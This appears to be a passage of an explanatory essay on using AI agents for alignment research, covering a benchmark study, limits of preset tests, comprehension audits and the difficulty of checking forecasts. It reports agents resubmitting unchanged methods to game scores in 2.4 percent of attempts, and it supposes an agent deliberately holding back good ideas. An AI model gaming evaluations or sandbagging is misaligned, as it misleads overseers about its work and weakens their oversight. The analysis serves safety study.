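Each problem had three to five tests. The score on a test was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that training closed, so a model that improved from 60 to 90 percent scored 0.75. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero. A method with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 therefore scored 0 overall, although its ordinary average is 0.6. This discouraged the agents from neglecting a difficult test.

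According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the problem. On all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

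Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each person had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their idea, while the agents could try about 150 methods. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 percent. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method performed only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

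Picking the best of many scores also overstates the agents' performance. Suppose 150 methods all have a true score of 50, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest measured score would then be about 58. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

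In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65 percent of the gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was trying to raise the score on this audit, so the result is weaker evidence of general improvement than the earlier Petri results.

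### What the scores leave out

Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because they could use preset tests, rather than open-ended human judgment, to decide whether a method worked. Their study therefore supports the claim that agents can do crisp alignment research, but it has little bearing on the argument about fuzzy research.

The tests cover only failures that someone has already thought of. A test of ordinary size will also probably miss very rare failures. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and experiments on those would take far longer than 30 minutes.

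Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They rejected methods that harmed the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but a method they accepted could have damaged something else. When the agents had only one test to improve, their methods didn't generalize. Success therefore depended on people choosing a varied set of tests, which requires judgment.

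The agents also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the researchers reported. A monitor can check for this misconduct because it breaks a definite rule, but it has no comparable rule for deciding whether ten better scores make a model safe to release.

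### Keeping agents to work that people can check

The simplest remedy is to give agents only research that experiments or mathematics can settle. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this. Experiments on AI models run quickly, and researchers can examine a model's internal workings far more easily than neuroscientists can examine a brain. Agents could also run many experiments on oversight itself, which might later help people judge research that experiments and mathematics can't settle.

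Someone still has to combine the results into an estimate of risk, and Carlsmith considers this work at least partly conceptual. If people do it, they have to absorb research that agents produce much faster than anyone can read, but handing the work to agents means giving up the restriction.

### Better evaluators and easier training tasks

People can also try to evaluate fuzzy work by breaking it into smaller questions, as in amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate. But some of these questions will also be fuzzy. For example, someone might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting the work is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know whether the parts of alignment research are easier to judge. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained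 people could evaluate new work in string theory, however finely it was divided.

Combining the answers is also difficult. In a typical debate, the parts form a logical argument, so the conclusion follows if every step is right, but in a safety assessment they are probabilities with connected uncertainties. The four studies showed that someone can judge every part correctly and still get a total that is wrong by a factor of 125.

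One suggestion is to have agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to read. Developers would score the new studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the originals' conclusions. People would have fewer connections to trace, but the scoring would also favor studies that reproduce any mistake the originals shared.

Developers could instead train agents on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. Suppose they want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since both tasks require an understanding of how models behave. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Finding out whether it can design good tests still requires someone who can recognize one.

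Carlsmith describes a partial check that uses physics problems at three levels of difficulty. People who can grade only the first two levels could train an agent on the first and test it on the second. Success on the second level would be some evidence that the agent can handle the third.

This approach relies on knowledge of the agent as well as its work. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes an alibi partly because the suspect couldn't have invented so many consistent details. The same details would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were vastly more intelligent.

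Researchers can test these remedies on questions with known answers. They could use tasks that experts can grade but novices can't, or finished research too recent for the agent to have seen in training. An oversight method that fails on those questions is unlikely to work on harder ones.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues would instead require people to understand the research before a company relies on it. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a *contribution*, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, no matter how much an AI system did.

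The meeting resembles a thesis defense. The team gets short notice, which makes it hard to cram, and its members may use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions. The auditors assess what the team understood when it did the work, rather than what it has learned since. They examine the team as a group, so one person may explain the code and another the results. The required depth depends on the subject:

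| Tier | What the team has to show | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | A thorough explanation | Design, how the software works, and how the team did the work and why |
| Familiarity | Good general knowledge and appropriate care | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | No more than the field as a whole understands | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behavior |

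One critical gap in knowledge is enough to fail. The company then has to pause work on the contribution and every release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors confirm the team has fixed the problem. A less important gap leads to a conditional pass with a deadline. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal, and individuals aren't supposed to face discipline for a failure.

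The company doesn't have to audit everything. If a share *r* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*.

If 25 percent of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, it takes 90. The method is good at revealing a general loss of understanding, which is its main purpose. It is much less likely to find a single misunderstood study. If auditors choose 17 contributions out of 1,000, they have a 1.7 percent chance of picking a particular one.

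A team can also understand a mistaken conclusion well. Nineteenth-century physicists could have explained the theory of the aether in detail, though it was wrong. The audits require the deepest knowledge of design and software, but only familiarity with findings and analysis, where many of the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues would arise. The audits should still help with errors that an attentive person would notice, such as an experiment that doesn't measure what the team thinks it does.

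Teams that rely on agents' arguments that nobody can follow should fail their audits. This would prevent blind trust, but the company would lose the benefits of any such argument that was correct, as with Christiano's particle accelerator.

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. This would make a trial easier, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

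### Strategy, forecasts and other advice

The same difficulty affects any advice that is useful only if it is right. Suppose an agent tells a city that the chance of a serious flood in the next ten years is 10 percent, and the city decides not to raise its flood wall. If the evidence supported 40 percent, people may die because of the advice, even though the agent's report is clear and breaks no rule.

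A detector can flag advice that cites an invented source or recommends something forbidden, such as switching off the flood warnings. But it would need a better forecast of its own to flag the 10 percent figure. Ignoring the report isn't a safe fallback either, because the city still has to decide about the wall.

Carlsmith counts forecasts of this kind as conceptual research because their outcomes will be known too late to help with the decision.

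When an agent makes frequent forecasts, people can use its track record to find errors. Suppose an agent gives a 10 percent chance to events that happen 20 percent of the time. After 100 independent forecasts, about 20 of the events will have happened instead of 10, and people can correct the agent. But strategic advice often concerns a decision that people make only once, and they learn almost nothing from a single forecast, because the event probably won't happen whether its chance is 10 or 20 percent.

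### Work that is merely poor

A detector also isn't meant to flag research that is dull or slightly wrong. Suppose agents write 1,000 harmless studies, of which 20 are valuable. A perfect detector would pass all 1,000. If each study takes two hours to read, a person would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to find the 20.

This matters if alignment researchers are short of time. Carlsmith worries that AI systems will speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labor. Agents that produce a lot of mediocre safety research would do little to close that gap, even if none of it was dangerous.

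An agent might also do poor work on purpose by holding back good ideas. Like Schneider's seller who never delivers, the agent would break no rule. To catch this, an overseer would have to know how good the agent's work could have been.

A poor study can also become dangerous after the detector has cleared it. Suppose an agent tests a model's honesty with questions that are too easy, and the model passes. The study does no harm while unread, but a year later someone may cite it in an assessment of a much more powerful system.
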